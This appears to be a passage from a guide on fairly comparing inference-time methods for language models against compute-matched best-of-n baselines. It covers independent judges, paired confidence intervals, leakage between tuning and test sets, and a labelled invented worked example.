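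As in Mirzaei's experiment, one pool of answers per question is enough for the whole baseline curve. Best-of-n doesn't even require random draws from the pool. Rank the $K$ answers to a question by reward, with rank 1 the highest. In a random subset of $n$ answers, the one with rank $r$ comes out on top with probability

$$\binom{K-r}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{K}{n}$$

With 16 answers and n = 4, the top three answers rank first in 25%, 20% and 15.7% of the possible subsets. Multiplying each answer's probability of ranking first by its judge score, then summing over all 16, gives the average result of best-of-4 on that question. The pool should be larger than the largest n on the curve, because when n equals the pool size there is only one possible subset and the estimate is noisy.

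Some methods activate only when their own criteria are met. Mirzaei recommends reporting how often this happens, after finding that Reflexion never triggered its reflection step when run with the smallest model.

### Judge with a scorer that did not select the answers

The final judge has to be independent of the reward model that chose the answers. It can be a panel of people, a different model, or a program that checks them.

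A single model judge is a weak choice because rating more responses does not remove the error that comes from the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied why safety ratings vary, using three judge models to rate 141 responses from four chatbots. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. Compared with one judge and one wording of the judging prompt, three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design at 120 times the cost reduced the error only slightly further.

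Those figures apply to a single safety rate. They probably overstate the problem for comparisons between methods, because a judge's strictness cancels out if it applies equally to both. Using several judges still makes sense because a judge's preference for one method's style does not cancel out. Messing suggests running a small pilot before the full test to find out where the variation comes from. People should also rate a sample of the answers to check that the model judges agree with them.

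A null test can catch faults anywhere in the set-up by comparing two batches of answers from the same model with the same settings, where the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this test to check a method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. If comparing best-of-4 with best-of-4 gives a significant difference (p < 0.05) much more than 5% of the time, something is wrong with the scoring or the statistics.

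Answer parsers also need testing. Mirzaei wrote the correct answer to each of 1,819 questions in six slightly different formats, and the parser read every one correctly. But all six formats put the answer in a box, so the test could not detect the fault Lyu found, where parsers missed answers stated in ordinary text. A better test would also include sentences from real outputs that state the answer without a box.

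The paper should report each method's average answer length, and the result with and without adjusting for length. If the new method's answers are longer, an easy extra check is to prompt the baseline for answers of the same length.

### Report the difference and its uncertainty

Two methods tested on the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference on each question and calculating the error from those differences. If $d_i$ is the difference on question $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average, the standard error is

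$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

and the 95% interval is $\bar d \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$. If the two methods' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference at no cost.

Some tests ask several questions about one passage or translate the same question into many languages. These questions are not independent, so the standard error needs to be corrected. When Miller did this for a reading test called DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For small tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs with different random seeds.

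Papers that make many comparisons will find some gains by luck. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes Holm's correction for this. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125, and so on until one misses its threshold. The library applies the correction to every pair of models, so an analyst can't loosen these thresholds by leaving out comparisons that showed no significant difference.

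### An invented example

Suppose a team builds a reward-guided decoder for giving advice (all figures here are invented). The language model and reward model are the same size. For each block of 20 tokens, the decoder generates five candidates, scores them and keeps the best. The team claims this gives better advice than best-of-n for the same computation.

The team tries 20 settings for each of the two methods on 300 held-out prompts, then tests both methods on 1,000 new prompts. Three judge models compare each answer with one plain sample from the language model, and the score is the win rate against that sample. For the baseline, the team draws 16 answers per prompt.

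Ordinary answers average 250 tokens, so each candidate in best-of-n takes 500 tokens of computation, 250 to write and 250 to score, ignoring the short prompts. The decoder's answers average 280 tokens, so with five candidates it uses 5 × 280 × 2 = 2,800 tokens.

| Method | Tokens per prompt | Win rate against a plain sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 250 | 50.0% |
| Best-of-2 | 1,000 | 56.0% |
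| Best-of-4 | 2,000 | 61.0% |
| Best-of-6 | 3,000 | 63.0% |
| Best-of-8 | 4,000 | 64.0% |
| Guided decoder | 2,800 | 64.5% |

The decoder's cost is 80% of the way from best-of-4 to best-of-6, so the score to beat is

$$61.0 + 0.8 \times (63.0 - 61.0) = 62.6$$

The decoder is ahead by 1.9 points. To get an interval, the team calculates the same weighted average of best-of-4 and best-of-6 on each prompt and subtracts it from the decoder's score. If these differences have a standard deviation of 45 points, the standard error is $45/\sqrt{1000} = 1.4$ points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to +4.7. Adjusting for the decoder's longer answers reduces the lead to 1.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +3.9.

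The team's results show that its decoder beats plain sampling by a wide margin. They don't show whether it is better than, worse than or equal to best-of-n with the same amount of compute, because the data are consistent with both a small loss and a useful gain. The team could have predicted this problem from the sample-size formula, since 1,000 prompts can reliably detect only a difference of about four points or more. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 4,000 prompts.

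A paper that compared the decoder only with plain sampling would have reported a 64.5% win rate, and readers could not have told that best-of-n could do almost as well.

### Equal tokens, unequal waiting time

Two methods that use the same amount of computation can differ greatly in speed and memory. Best-of-n can generate all its answers in parallel, while self-critique has to finish each round before starting the next. Mirzaei points out that measuring waiting time would make sequential methods look even worse, given enough hardware to run the parallel samples.

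A phone may not have enough memory to sample several answers in parallel. Each answer needs memory for its intermediate results, so a device that can hold only one answer at a time has to generate them one after another. On a busy server, parallel sampling takes up capacity that could serve other users.

Total computation is still the best default measure, since it depends least on the hardware. If speed or memory is part of the claim, the paper should also plot a second curve against seconds or gigabytes, and state the hardware used and the number of requests it handled at once.

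### Tuning and leaked answers

Tuning requires labelled questions, and their answers can leak into the test unless the team carefully splits the questions into separate tuning and test sets. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, contains the same 250 questions in each of ten languages. If the French version of a question is in the tuning set and the German version is in the test set, the answer has leaked. The team should keep all versions of a question in the same set.

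Sometimes a team has no labels to spare for tuning, for example in a new field with a few dozen expert-rated cases. It should then fix both methods' settings before seeing any results and report the baseline at several settings, so that readers can see how much the results depend on that choice. This gives weaker evidence than proper tuning.

### Methods valued for something else

A developer may prefer a steering vector because it helps explain what the model is doing, or a decoder because it can adapt to each user without retraining. Such a method does not need to beat others on quality. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers not to call it a weakness when a method fails to beat the best known result, unless the authors claim that it does.

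If a paper claims a benefit such as interpretability or personalisation, that benefit needs its own baseline. To support a claim about interpretability, researchers could test whether people predict the model's behaviour better from its active features than from its prompt. For personalisation, the natural baseline is a prompt that states the user's preferences.

The paper should also report how much quality the method loses in exchange for its benefit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence bounds fixed in advance, which would work here too. Suppose the team in the invented example had valued its decoder for personalisation and decided beforehand that losing up to two points was acceptable. The interval stays above −2 even after the length adjustment, so the team could claim that the decoder meets that limit. It could not make that claim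 if it had chosen the limit after seeing the result.

### A cheaper minimum for small groups

Running strong baselines does not always take expensive hardware. Mirzaei ran all 36 comparisons without a graphics processor, although with models of at most 7 billion parameters. A group that still cannot afford the full procedure could do the following:

- Run plain sampling, a prompt containing the same information as the method, and one sampling baseline.
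- Set n so that the sampling baseline costs slightly more than the method. In the invented example, that means best-of-6 and no curve.
- Try the same number of settings for each method, even if it is only five.
- Use about 300 test prompts, report the paired interval, and have people check 50 of the judge's decisions.
- Publish every output, so that others can add baselines later.

If the method beats a baseline that uses more compute, the group does not need to interpolate. If it loses narrowly, the result is unclear and the group should say so. Sampling six 250-token answers to each of 300 prompts takes 450,000 generated tokens, which is little compute for most models. The main drawback is low precision, since with the same variation as in the example, a test on 300 prompts can reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more.

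A research group can also narrow its claim. Under ACL Rolling Review's guidelines, a paper needs enough evidence for the claim it makes, and reviewers should treat other experiments as suggestions. Reviewers should ask for comparisons with closed commercial models only if the claim depends on them. A group that claims only to improve on plain sampling does not need a best-of-n baseline, as long as the title and abstract make no broader claim.

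### What a reviewer can check from the paper alone

Reviewers have little time to check baselines. ACL Rolling Review (2026) describes a reviewing crisis, with about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. A reviewer can make the following checks without running any code.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Claim in the abstract | It says "outperforms existing methods", but the main table contains only plain sampling |
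| Prompts | The method's prompt contains criteria or examples that the baseline's does not |
| Tuning | The paper gives a search range for the method and "default settings" for the baseline |
| Cost | There is no token count per question, or it leaves out the reward model |
| Judge | The same reward model selects the answers and scores them |
| Length | The paper does not give average answer lengths |
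| Uncertainty | There is no interval on the difference, or the paper combines wins and ties |

These checks cannot reveal a software fault like the one in DeepSpeed or show whether the authors tried as many baseline settings as they report. Both require the code and the outputs.

ACL Rolling Review advises reviewers to name a missing baseline instead of writing that the paper lacks recent baselines. A useful comment on the invented decoder would be: "The paper claims a gain at equal computation but compares only with single answers. Best-of-6 with the same reward model would use about as much computation." The authors would know what to run, and the editor could see why the claim depends on it.
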